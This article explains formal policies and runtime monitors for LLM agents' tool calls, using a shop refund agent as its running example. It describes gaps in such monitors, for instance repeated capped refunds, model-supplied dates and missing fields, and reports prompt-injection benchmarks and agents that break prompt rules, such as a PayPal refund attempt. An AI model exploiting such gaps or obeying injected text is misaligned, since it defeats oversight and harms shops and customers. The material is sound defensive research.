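# Formal specifications of what language-model agents may do with their tools

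## Tool calls, traces and what it means to specify an agent

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop that proposes actions, reads their results and continues until a task ends. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests, each with a tool name and arguments, that the surrounding software executes. With the right tools, an agent can look up an order, refund a payment, send an email or run a command on a server. A formal specification of an agent precisely describes which calls it may make, in which order and under which conditions. Security engineers have long written rules for programs they do not fully trust, and built other programs to enforce them. Since 2023, researchers and companies have applied this method to agents.

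### The agent loop and its trace

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into a model, a tool runner and a runtime that connects the two. The model receives a text, which at first contains its instructions and the user's request, and produces more text. If the runtime finds a tool call in that output, it passes the call to the tool runner, which executes it on the databases and accounts it controls and returns a result. The runtime adds the call and the result to the model's text and runs the model on it again.

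The model never accesses the database directly. Its reasoning has outside effects only through the tool calls it leads to, so Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo check the calls as they leave the model (*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, 2026).

Take a shop's customer-service agent with five tools. `authenticate` establishes who the customer is, and `get_order` reads an order. `approve` submits a refund to the shop's returns system, which grants or refuses it. `refund` pays the money back, and `send_confirmation` emails the customer. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back. A good run looks like this:

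| | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `authenticate(email="rosa@example.com")` | customer C207 |
| 2 | `get_order(order="4471")` | kettle, $38, delivered, owner C207 |
| 3 | `approve(order="4471", amount=38)` | granted |
| 4 | `refund(order="4471", amount=38)` | paid |
| 5 | `send_confirmation(order="4471")` | sent |

This ordered record of calls, with their arguments and results, is the agent's trace. It leaves out the conversation with the customer and anything the model wrote to itself. In Xiao and colleagues' version, each call has one position in the trace, and its result is added only when the tool returns. A program that inspects call 4 before the call runs can therefore check the amount and the earlier approval, but not whether the payment will go through.

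### Specifications and monitors

A specification defines a set of allowed traces. The set is usually infinite, so people write a condition instead of listing its members. For example, the condition might be "every refund on an order comes after a granted approval for that order", and the set then contains every trace that meets it. The trace above meets this condition, as do the empty trace and a trace in which the agent authenticates the customer and then stops. The trace above would fail the condition if call 3 were removed.

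Specifications refer to traces because the order of calls matters. After call 3 is deleted, every remaining call also occurs in the good run, so a check that looks at one call at a time finds no violation. Xiao and colleagues constructed four violating traces of this kind, all of which a guard with no memory of earlier calls misses by design. They include a refund with no policy check before it and a run with more than the two transfers its rule permits.

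Some requirements do not fit even this framework because they concern the pattern across many runs. For example, the shop may want its agent to refuse refunds equally often in two regions. No single trace can break that rule. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker give a similar example from security in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), where a rule requires the cryptographic keys used over all runs to be uniformly distributed. A program that monitors one run at a time cannot enforce either rule.

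A policy is a specification written for enforcement in a given deployment or task. A monitor is a program outside the model that checks each proposed call against a policy. It holds the call back, appends it to the trace and determines whether the longer trace can still stay in the allowed set. If it can, the tool runs; otherwise, the monitor rejects the call. The monitor that Xiao and colleagues built removes the rejected call from its copy of the trace. It also sends the model a short message, for instance that a refund needs a policy check first, so that the model can try something else.

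Whether a call is well formed, whether it is permitted and whether it serves the task are three separate questions. The call `refund(order="4471", amount="a lot")` is not well formed, and software can reject it without checking the trace. `refund(order="4471", amount=38)` is well formed, but it is not permitted before the approval. Now suppose the customer has a second order, a lamp, for which the returns system has also approved a refund. If the agent refunds the lamp when the customer asked about the kettle, the call is well formed and the approval rule permits it, but it doesn't serve the task because the customer still has no refund for the cracked kettle.

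An agent that refuses every request never makes a forbidden tool call, but it is also useless, so researchers need a measure of both compliance and usefulness. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) define the safe success rate as the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly while its actions also satisfy the specification.

### Safety, liveness and what halting can enforce

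Requirements on traces differ in when a violation becomes visible. "No refund before approval" is a safety property because approval granted after a refund does not undo the violation. Every trace that violates a safety property has some finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property.

"Every refund is followed by a confirmation" is a liveness property because any unfinished trace can still continue in a way that satisfies it. The confirmation is missing after call 4, but the agent may still send it at call 5 or after twenty other calls. Whether the agent has met the requirement is therefore settled only when the session ends. The monitor of Xiao and colleagues keeps such a requirement pending, reminds the agent of it at the end of the session, and records a failure if the confirmation still does not come.

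In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred B. Schneider worked out what this difference means for enforcement. The paper considers monitors that check a program step by step and can intervene only by stopping it. Such a monitor observes a single run, so the requirement must be one that each run meets or fails on its own. The monitor also has no information about later steps, and the run might end at any moment, so it must stop a run that is in violation now even if a later step would have corrected the violation. Finally, any rejection must come after a finite number of steps. Together, these constraints define a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt a run can enforce only safety properties.

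Not every safety property can be enforced by stopping the agent. "The confirmation goes out within 60 seconds of the refund" is a safety property because a breach occurs at a definite moment, the sixty-first second. But stopping the agent can't prevent the breach, because time keeps passing. Schneider made this point about a rule that limits how many seconds a user may wait for a resource, and noted that the rule becomes enforceable if it counts execution steps instead.

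In another of the paper's examples, a customer pays for a service, and the seller should then provide it. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else, but the seller can still do nothing. Similarly, a monitor could block every call except `send_confirmation` after a refund, but the refund agent could still end the session without notifying the customer.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that a monitor able to insert its own actions and suppress the program's can enforce strictly more than safety, including some liveness properties. A monitor that itself called `send_confirmation` after each successful refund would be of this kind. Rejecting a call and letting the model try again does not extend what a monitor can enforce. By Schneider's analysis, allowing a monitor to notify the program of a violation instead of stopping it does not enlarge the class of enforceable requirements.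 The retry is still worth offering because it helps the agent finish its work.

### What a monitor guarantees, and on what conditions

If the specification is a safety property, no run that the monitor allows violates it, whichever model proposes the calls and whatever an attacker has written into the material the model reads. This guarantee depends on three things outside the logic.

Every consequential call has to pass through the monitor. Schneider's standard example, a rule against sending messages after reading a file, works only if the rule's author has found every way to send a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The refund agent would have the same problem if it could also reach the payment provider from a command line, because a rule on the `refund` tool would not cover that route. The agent must also be unable to alter the monitor's program or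 records.

The facts the monitor relies on have to be true. Before an agent opens an order, Kamath and colleagues' system checks that the customer has authenticated and queries the shop's data to confirm that the order belongs to that customer. If the data wrongly list that customer as the owner, the call goes through. Xiao and colleagues likewise assume that the surrounding software reports events faithfully, and they treat protecting that channel as out of scope.

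The specification also has to match what its author meant. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a refund needs earlier approval and may not exceed $42. The monitor stops a proposed refund of $50 before any money moves. Two refunds of $40 would both pass, because the limit applies to each call, not to the total. The monitor enforces the formula whether or not the shop intended that. Schneider recommends checking for such problems with standard software engineering methods, such as deriving consequences from the formal rule and running it on test scenarios to look for surprising results.

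### Three test environments

Much of the evidence on agents and rules comes from a few simulated workplaces. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a retail shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. A language model plays the customer, and the agent works under a written company policy. A run succeeds if the final database matches the annotated one and the agent's replies contain the required information. Because the scoring doesn't check the steps in between, an agent can process a return without the explicit confirmation the policy requires and still pass, an outcome later work calls corrupt success.

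*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom help desk with 114 tasks. The simulated customer also has tools, such as one that switches a phone's airplane mode on or off, and the agent has to talk the customer through the repair. The benchmark scores these tasks by testing the final state, such as whether the phone has service.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents against prompt injections, which are pieces of text placed in material the agent reads, such as an email, and meant to make it follow someone else's instructions. The benchmark combines 97 office and personal tasks in four settings (email and calendar, Slack, travel booking and banking) with attackers' goals to produce 629 security cases. Ordinary code then checks the final state to determine whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's.

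Failures in both environments show what rules about tool calls can miss. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed retail runs of an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. They attributed 55% of the failures to a wrong argument or wrong information given to the customer, and 25% to a wrong decision about what the domain's rules required. The larger group contains many calls like the refund for the lamp, which had the right type but the wrong content, and a rule about permitted calls would not catch most of those. Xiao and colleagues replayed AgentDojo's recorded attacks through their monitor, and 82% of the attacks it missed involved no malicious tool call. The injected text had only diverted the agent or changed its reply.

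Scores from different versions of the customer-service tests are hard to compare. A later release, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguities in all three domains. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that tasks with no solution or no single right answer remain after revision.

### Why a rule in the prompt is not a specification

Agents in τ-bench receive the company policy as prose in the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the conversation starts. Many deployed agents get their rules the same way. Such prose often doesn't determine which traces are allowed, and even when it does, it doesn't prevent the agent from producing other traces.

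*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) audited the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench clause by clause and found 17 places where a competent employee could defend more than one action. For example, the airline policy forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets and allows them on other tickets, but it also allows basic economy customers to upgrade their cabin. It doesn't specify whether the agent may upgrade a ticket first and then change the flight. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 handled this case inconsistently, both across models and across repeated trials. In the τ³-bench revision, the benchmark's maintainers also settled two tasks under this clause in opposite ways, permitting the workaround in one and refusing it in the other.

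Retail had two such gaps, but neither affected any score because the code already enforced one reading of the policy. For example, the policy doesn't say whether an order that the agent has already modified can still be cancelled, but the tool changes the order's status after a modification and then rejects further changes. A formal specification also commits to one reading, and lets anyone who disagrees see which one it is. It does not close the gap between what a company wrote and what it wanted. *PolicyBank* (2026) treats that gap as a separate problem, using τ-bench tasks whose annotated answer contradicts the written policy.

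A model can break a rule in its prompt even when the rule is clear. In one test by Kamath and colleagues, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The system prompt allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model at the time, attempted the PayPal refund anyway. When a formal check applied the same rule to the tool call, the agent refused the request and passed the case to a human.

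Good scores are weak evidence that an agent uses its policy. When Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from the prompt of their GPT-4o agent, its success rate in retail fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, because it could complete most of the tasks with common sense alone. In the airline domain, where the rules are more arbitrary, the rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

How reliably an agent follows a rule in its prompt also depends on the model. Xiao and colleagues gave agents written procedures in seven service domains and measured how often they held back on tasks that the procedures forbid. With the rules in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash held back in 94% of cases and the weaker Flash-Lite in 45%. With a monitor, both held back in 98%.

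Attackers further widen the difference between stating a policy in the prompt and enforcing it with a monitor. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that language models work directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data. The model therefore has to weigh the policy in its prompt against a hostile sentence in a customer's email, whereas a monitor that reads only the calls and the recorded facts does not.

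## Rules that judge one tool call at a time

The simplest policies use only the proposed call and a few current facts, such as which customer has logged in, with no record of earlier calls. The $42 cap on refunds is typical, because it applies to each refund regardless of what came before in the trace. Researchers and cloud companies have built several languages for such rules. The languages differ mainly in how they treat a call that breaks a rule and a call that no rule covers.

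### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a language in which each rule names an event, some conditions and a response. In simplified form, with `|` between alternatives, the grammar is:

```
rule NAME  trigger EVENT  check PREDICATES  enforce RESPONSES  end

EVENT      =  a call to a named tool | a change of state | the end of the task
PREDICATE  =  True | False | !PREDICATE | a test that the user supplies
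RESPONSE   =  stop | user_inspection | llm_self_examine | invoke_action(...)
```

The refund limit becomes:

```
rule @refund_limit
trigger refund
check !refund_at_most(42)
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent proposes a refund, AgentSpec evaluates the predicates and carries out the response if all of them are true. A rule therefore describes the bad case, which is why the limit has a `!` ("not") in front of it. The language has no arithmetic, so someone at the shop has to write `refund_at_most` as a Python function.

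Here the response sends a $50 refund to a member of staff for review. If the response were `stop`, the whole run would end and the customer would get no answer. `llm_self_examine` tells the model about the violation and lets it plan a different action, and `invoke_action` runs an action that the rule's author chose in advance.

Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent. A coding agent received 750 risky instructions from a benchmark called RedCode-Exec, 30 in each of 25 categories. It tried to run a program in 422 cases, and hand-written rules flagged 333 of them. Most of the misses fell in two categories where the agent's code did not contain the flaw the instruction asked for. Outside those two categories, the rules flagged 91%. Wang and colleagues then inspected the flagged programs as a user would, and let about one in six run because they could do no harm.

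Without the rules, an agent controlling a robot arm completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, such as pouring water onto a laptop. With them, it completed none in any of the ten categories, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, rules from earlier work prevented every traffic violation.

The researchers wrote the coding rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so the result mainly shows that the language can express risks someone has already described. The paper doesn't name the model that drove the agents. The researchers also had OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, write rules from a tenth of the cases, and these caught 87% of the risky programs in the rest. Some of o1's other rules were crude. Given a vague requirement about pouring liquids safely, it banned pouring altogether, which also stopped the robot from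 watering a houseplant.

### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, start from permissions instead. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool:

```
EFFECT TOOL when { CONDITIONS } fallback RESPONSE

EFFECT     =  allow | forbid
CONDITION  =  a test on the arguments, using <, <=, =, in or a text pattern,
              combined with and, or, not
RESPONSE   =  end the run | ask the user | return a message to the agent
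```

For the refund limit, one line is enough, but two are better:

```
allow  refund when { amount <= 42 }
forbid refund when { not (amount <= 42) }
       fallback return "Refunds are limited to $42."
```

For each call, Progent collects the rules about that tool and checks the `forbid` rules before the `allow` rules. It applies the first rule whose conditions hold. A $50 refund matches the `forbid` rule, so the agent receives the message instead of a result and can continue the task. A $38 refund matches only the `allow` rule and runs unchanged. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call.

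Because of that default, the first line alone would stop the $50 refund. The second line supplies a useful message and protects the limit from later edits. If a colleague adds `allow refund when { amount <= 100 }` to a policy that contains only permissions, the looser rule takes effect, since a call needs just one permission. The `forbid` line keeps the original limit in force even after that edit.

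A policy of this kind allows a call exactly when no `forbid` rule matches it and at least one `allow` rule does. This condition is a logical formula over the tool's arguments, so Progent can compare two policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a formula. The solver searches for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. If no such call exists, the new policy is no more permissive than the old one.

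Progent needs the comparison because a language model writes a policy for each task and revises it as the agent reads new material, some of which may come from an attacker. Revisions that only remove permissions take effect at once, but any that add a permission need approval, either from a person or from a setting the user chose.

Shi and colleagues ran AgentDojo with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which served as the agent and also wrote the policies, except for hand-written rules that allowed harmless read-only tools. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defense and in 1.0% with Progent, while the agent's success rate on users' tasks stayed about as high. They approved every added permission automatically to imitate a careless user. When a security-conscious person reviewed the policies instead, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of revisions added permissions, so the reviewer would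 have had little to do after the initial policy.

On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still worked used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Hand-written rules based on knowledge of which tools to trust stopped these attacks too.

Progent's absolute gain is smaller for models that resist attacks better on their own. With Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, AgentDojo attacks succeeded in 6.8% of cases without a defense and 0.5% with Progent. The AgentDojo figures exclude two attacks that steer the agent from one legitimate hotel to another. Shi and colleagues consider these attacks unrealistic because an attacker who controls the hotel listing could just falsify it. But the attacks are also hard to stop with a rule about permitted calls, because the user asked for a hotel booking.

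### Defaults, conflicts and missing data

If no rule applies to a call, AgentSpec lets it run (default allow), while Progent blocks it (default deny). Suppose a shop adds a tool that issues gift cards and forgets to write a rule for it. Staff will notice the missing rule under default deny the first time a customer needs a gift card, but under default allow they may not notice until money is missing.

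Cedar, an open-source language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed for deciding who may do what, also denies by default. Any matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit` rule, regardless of their order. An administrator can therefore shut off every tool with a single unconditional `forbid`, without first finding all the existing permissions. AWS's *Common policy patterns* recommends this for emergencies.

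Other systems leave the choice to the administrator. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for the company's agent governance toolkit, requires four ways of resolving conflicts. Suppose a company-wide rule with priority 5 denies refunds over $42, and a rule with priority 1, written for this one agent, allows any refund to a Gold customer. A Gold customer asks for $60:

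| Strategy | What decides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides | Any matching denial | Refused |
| Allow overrides | Any matching permission | Paid |
| Priority (the default) | The rule with the highest priority number | Refused |
| Most specific | The rule with the narrowest scope | Paid |

The same two rules can allow or block the payment, depending on a strategy setting that appears in neither rule, so a reviewer has to know that setting to tell what the rules do.

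Missing data cause a less visible problem, because in Microsoft's draft a condition on a field that doesn't exist is false. If a refund call arrives with no amount, the rule "deny if the amount is over 42" doesn't match, and since the draft's default is to allow, the call runs. If the tool treats a missing amount as a request for a full refund, the refund can exceed the cap. The rule "allow if the amount is at most 42", combined with default deny, gives the same results when the amount is present but blocks the call when it is missing.

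The draft requires a denial when the engine itself fails, but it is less consistent about errors involving the outside policy engines that the engine can consult. One clause allows the default action to apply when they return an error, while another requires a denial after any error in communicating with them.

### Checking Cedar rules in advance

A Cedar rule has an effect, a scope (who is acting, which action, on which resource) and a condition. With AWS's longer names shortened, and the amount declared as a whole number, the refund limit is:

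```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 42 };
```

Cedar has no loops and no operations that change stored data. This makes it weaker than a programming language, but it also lets software translate every rule into a formula and prove things about all possible requests without running any of them. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives several examples of mistakes that the company's analysis tool finds this way.

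In one example, a rule permits refunds if the customer's tier is Gold and the tier is Platinum, where the author meant "or". No customer has both tiers, so the rule never permits anything, and the solver proves that no request can satisfy its condition. In another, one rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers and a second forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. Each rule passes the solver's check on its own, but the first has no effect because the second forbids every refund it permits.

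The analysis can't detect a rule that is consistent but wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a requirement that refunds be "$500 or less" and then gives a rule that tests `amount < 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly $500. The rule contains no contradiction for a solver to find, so only someone who compares it with the requirement will see the error. The same problem affects systems that translate written policies into Cedar automatically, such as the one in Mondl, Maisel and Brock's *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which uses a language model as the translator.

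### Cedar and Microsoft's specification around deployed agents

AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, has a gateway that checks each of an agent's calls against Cedar rules before passing it on to a remote tool. The policy feature became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Once an administrator attaches a policy, the gateway blocks everything that the policy doesn't permit. It also leaves any tool that the policy would always refuse off the list it gives the agent. A log-only mode records the decisions without enforcing them, so a team can see what a new rule would have blocked.

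A Cedar rule can test the user's identity and customer tier, which can come from a signed login token that the model can't alter. It can also test the tool's arguments, which come from the model and may be wrong. A cap on the amount still works, because the rule tests the same number that the tool will pay. But AWS also gives a rule against refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and the rule reads that date from the arguments. If the agent supplies a recent date for an old order, by mistake or because an attacker manipulated the agent, the refund goes through unless the tool checks the date against the shop's records.

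The *Agent Control Specification* (ACS), which Microsoft announced in June 2026, defines when the software running an agent should consult a policy, what information it should send and what answers it may get back. The policy itself can be written in Cedar or in Rego, another widely used policy language. The software consults it at eight checkpoints: the start and end of the session, the user's input, the final output, and before and after each model call and each tool call. At each one, the policy can allow the step, allow it with a warning, deny it, send it to someone for approval or substitute an edited version, for example with private data removed. If the evaluation fails, the step is denied.

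Microsoft argues that ordinary access control is too narrow for agents because it checks only whether a credential is allowed to call a resource. Permission to post on Slack is harmless while the agent is summarizing a meeting but dangerous after it has read a confidential document. But ACS keeps no memory between checks. The surrounding software has to send a complete snapshot for each check and carry out the verdict. A policy can take earlier calls into account only if the snapshot includes them. ACS was announced as a public preview, at version 0.3.1-beta.

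### A theft, and ten refunds of $42

The simplest policy is a list of permitted tools. The refund agent needs all five of its tools, so all five are on the list. Suppose a customer persuades the agent to refund $3,800 for the $38 kettle. The agent calls the same tool as in a proper refund, so the list permits both. Taking `refund` off the list would prevent the theft, but it would also stop the agent from issuing proper refunds.

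Shi and colleagues' experiments show the same dilemma. One defense they compared with Progent has a model pick the tools the task needs and removes the rest. It let more attacks through than Progent, and the agent completed fewer tasks with it, because this defense can only block a tool entirely or allow every use of it.

A limit on the refund amount stops the $3,800 refund but not ten refunds of $42, which pay out $420 for the same kettle. Choosing a different limit does not fix this. Let *A* be the set of calls that the rules allow, and suppose that the facts the rules depend on stay the same during the session. Then the allowed traces are exactly the finite sequences of calls from *A*, in any order and with repetition allowed. If *A* contains a $42 refund, the agent can issue it any number of times, so the rules cannot express "at most one refund per order" without forbidding all refunds.

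A cap on the number of calls helps only a little. By default, Microsoft's draft engine stops an agent after ten tool calls per request, which is just enough for the ten refunds. The good run in the kettle example takes five calls, so the shop can't set the cap below five, and a cap of five would still allow five refunds of $42, or $210 in total.

The usual remedy is to store the history elsewhere and include a summary of it in the data the rule checks. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* includes a count of calls among the facts that a Cedar rule can test, and an ACS snapshot could hold the total already refunded on an order. The rule "already refunded plus this amount is at most 42" would then stop the second refund while still checking only one call at a time. Rules in AWS's gateway have access to less information. AWS's *Schema constraints*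 lists the tool's arguments as the only context they may use, and although the 90-day rule also uses the current time, neither source provides a field for earlier calls. Mondl and colleagues describe Cedar as stateless by design and name rules about the order of actions as future work.

AgentSpec instead passes the whole trajectory so far to its Python predicates, so a predicate could add up earlier refunds or look for an approval. But the rule would then show only a name such as `total_refunds_at_most(42)`, and the logic that could be wrong would be in the code behind it. When a summary is supplied from outside, the guarantee also depends on whoever keeps the total. If two refunds run at once and both are checked against a total of zero, both pass.

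### Speed, length and review

Rules that judge each call separately can be checked quickly. In Wang and colleagues' tests, evaluating the predicates took one to three milliseconds, while an average agent run took 10 to 25 seconds. AWS reports that the time to evaluate a Cedar policy is proportional to the policy's size in common cases, and evaluation always finishes because Cedar has no loops. A team can therefore check every call without noticeably slowing the agent, unless a rule has to wait for a person or another model.

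The rules are also few and short. Twelve AgentSpec rules covered the 250 hazardous tasks for the robot arm, and one rule about pouring covered 96 of them. The rules are short partly because Python code outside them does some of the checking. Progent and Cedar put the test on the amount in the rule itself, so a manager who doesn't program can probably check it against the company's refund policy.

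Cedar's analysis is most useful for reviewing changes to a rule, which is harder than reading the rule itself. In AWS's example, a rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. An editor then limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The exception now covers fewer orders, so an order of 73 limited-edition items qualifies for a discount that the old rule refused, even though the longer text looks stricter. Cedar's analysis compares the two versions over all possible requests and labels the new one more permissive, so the editor doesn't have to think of a test case like the 73-item order.

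## Temporal logic for the order of tool calls

The rule "no refund before approval" relates two calls, so a policy that checks each call separately can enforce it only if other software records the earlier calls. Temporal logic expresses the order of calls in the rule itself. Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for specifying concurrent programs, which may run forever. An agent's session ends, so researchers who specify agents often use LTLf, a variant for finite traces. The definitions below follow De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*.

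### The operators

An LTLf formula is built from atoms, which are predicates that come out true or false at each position in the trace. The refund agent needs three. `refund` is true when the call is to the refund tool, and `confirm` when it is to `send_confirmation`. `approved` is true when the call is to `approve` and the returns system grants the request. Besides "not", "and", "or" and "if ... then" (written `->`), the language has four operators that relate one position to others. In a trace of *n* calls, they mean:

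| Formula | Name | True at position *i* if |
|---|---|---|
| `X p` | next | position *i* + 1 exists and `p` is true there |
| `F p` | eventually | `p` is true at some position from *i* to *n* |
| `G p` | always | `p` is true at every position from *i* to *n* |
| `p U q` | until | `q` is true at some position *j* from *i* to *n*, and `p` is true at every position from *i* to *j* − 1 |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 1. In the kettle trace, the refund is call 4 and the confirmation is call 5, so `F refund` is true at positions 1 to 4 and false at 5, and `X confirm` is true only at position 4.

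At the last call in a session, `X p` is false whatever `p` is, because there is no next call. To forbid two refunds in a row, the shop can write `G(refund -> not X refund)`. The similar formula `G(refund -> X(not refund))` also rejects any session that ends with a refund. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that `G F confirm` means on an infinite trace that confirmations never stop coming, but on a finite trace it means only that the last call is a confirmation.

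Nested operators can express rules that no check of single calls can. `G(refund -> not X F refund)` allows at most one refund in a session, so it would have stopped the second of the ten $42 refunds. LTLf still cannot express some properties, such as a trace having an even number of calls. De Giacomo and Vardi's extension, LDLf, adds regular expressions and can express this property, and checking whether a formula is satisfiable has the same worst-case complexity as in LTLf.

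### Two readings of "no refund before approval"

The shop's rule has two reasonable formalisations:

```
strong:   (not refund) U approved
weak:     ((not refund) U approved)  or  G(not refund)
```

The strong formula forbids refunds until an approval and also requires the approval to occur. The weak formula has a second way to be true, which is that the session contains no refund at all. The pattern is common enough to have its own operator, "weak until", which Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* defines in the same way. The two formulas disagree about ordinary sessions:

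| Session | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| The kettle refund | satisfied | satisfied |
| A customer asks where a parcel is, and the agent looks up the order | violated | satisfied |
| The returns system refuses a refund, and the agent pays nothing | violated | satisfied |
| The agent pays a refund without approval | violated | violated |

The word "before" leaves open whether the earlier event has to happen. For a shop that also answers delivery questions, the weak formula is clearly the better choice. But a company that writes "don't close a complaint before a supervisor has reviewed it", which has the same grammatical form, may well want every complaint reviewed.

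Published systems use both readings. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) translates "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" with the strong operator and "don't go to bedside table before going to bookshelf" with the weak one. Xiao and colleagues give an example in which an approval must occur, but in a list of typical properties they formalise "refund only after a policy check" so that a session without refunds passes.

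People also misread the formulas. In the user study *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), participants translated English sentences into LTL, and 47%, 28% and 47% of their answers in three rounds were wrong. When they judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula, the most common recorded mistake was treating the strong "until" as the weak one.

The confirmation rule, `G(refund -> F confirm)`, requires a confirmation at some point after every refund. The kettle trace satisfies it. So does a session with two refunds and a single confirmation email at the end, because that email counts for both. The formula cannot link the email to a particular order because its atoms identify only tools.

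### From formula to automaton

Software can compile any LTLf formula into a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace one call at a time and accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. The strong approval rule needs three states:

| State | After `approved` | After `refund` | After any other call | Accepts a trace that ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Cleared | Broken | Waiting | No |
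| Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Yes |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | No |

The automaton starts in Waiting. On the kettle trace, `authenticate` and `get_order` leave it there. The granted approval moves it to Cleared, where it stays through the refund and the confirmation, so it accepts the trace. If the agent skips the approval, the refund moves the automaton from Waiting to Broken, and no later call can move it out. A monitor checks each transition before the tool runs, so it can reject this refund before the shop pays it. The monitor needs to store only the current state, however long the session gets.

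The automaton for the weak rule has the same states and transitions, and differs only in that it accepts a trace that ends in Waiting. Both automata enter Broken on the same calls, so a monitor blocks the same refunds under either rule. A shop that uses its rule only for blocking might never notice which version it has. The choice matters when the shop uses the rule to score finished sessions, because the strong version counts every delivery question as a failure.

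Using one rule for both jobs is nevertheless a major attraction of temporal logic, and *AgentLTL* (2026) presents a specification language for that purpose. In its opening example, two runs of an agent give the same answer to a question about some code, but only one searches and reads the files first. A rule about the order of calls can distinguish them, which a check of the final answer can't do.

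### Four verdicts on an unfinished trace

A monitor has to judge a trace while the agent is still adding to it. "Satisfied" and "violated" are too coarse for this, because a later call may change the answer. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, therefore use four verdicts, which come from earlier work on monitoring programs:

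- Permanently satisfied: the trace satisfies the formula, and so does every continuation.
- Currently satisfied: the trace satisfies the formula, but some continuation violates it.
- Currently violated: the trace violates the formula, but some continuation satisfies it.
- Permanently violated: the trace violates the formula, and so does every continuation.

During the kettle session, the verdicts develop as follows:

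| After | Strong approval rule | Weak approval rule | Confirmation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `authenticate` | currently violated | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| `get_order` | currently violated | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| `approve` | permanently satisfied | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| `refund` | permanently satisfied | permanently satisfied | currently violated |
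| `send_confirmation` | permanently satisfied | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied |

A monitor should block a call only if the call would make the verdict "permanently violated". If it also blocked calls that leave a rule "currently violated", the strong approval rule would stop the agent from authenticating the customer, and the confirmation rule would stop every refund.

The verdicts come directly from the automaton's states. An accepting state is permanently satisfied if the automaton can reach only accepting states from it, and currently satisfied otherwise. A non-accepting state is permanently violated if the automaton can't reach any accepting state from it, and currently violated otherwise. De Giacomo and colleagues proved that a single automaton labelled this way always gives the right verdict.

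The automaton for the confirmation rule has two states, "nothing owed", which accepts, and "confirmation owed", which does not. A refund moves it from the first to the second, and a confirmation email moves it back. Because another refund could always break the rule and another email could repair it, the verdict is final only when the session ends.

### Safety Chip and the decision to stop

Yang and colleagues' system, Safety Chip, is an early use of this method with language-model agents that control household robots. A person writes constraints in English, GPT-4 translates them into LTL, and an expert checks the resulting formulas. The system then compiles the formulas into one automaton. When the agent proposes an action that would break a constraint, the system blocks it, and GPT-4 explains the violation so that the agent can plan again. In one run, a constraint required the agent to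 turn on the coffee machine before picking up a book. The agent tried to pick up the book first, but after the error message it went to the coffee machine.

Safety Chip also checks the agent's decision to stop. In the same run, the agent put the book on the shelf and declared the task done. The system rejected the decision because two constraints required the agent to visit the television and put mail on a table after shelving the book. The agent then went to fetch the mail.

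A monitor can enforce a version of the confirmation rule if the agent has to propose `done` before its session ends. The shop can then forbid `done` while a confirmation is outstanding, which is a safety property. This is weaker than the original rule because the agent may run out of time or the customer may leave. *MENTOR* (2026) also supports obligations that an agent must meet before `done`. It compiles its rules into a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment determines the results. If a call is safe but brings the agent no closer to meeting its obligations, it still runs, and the agent receives advice about a call that would.

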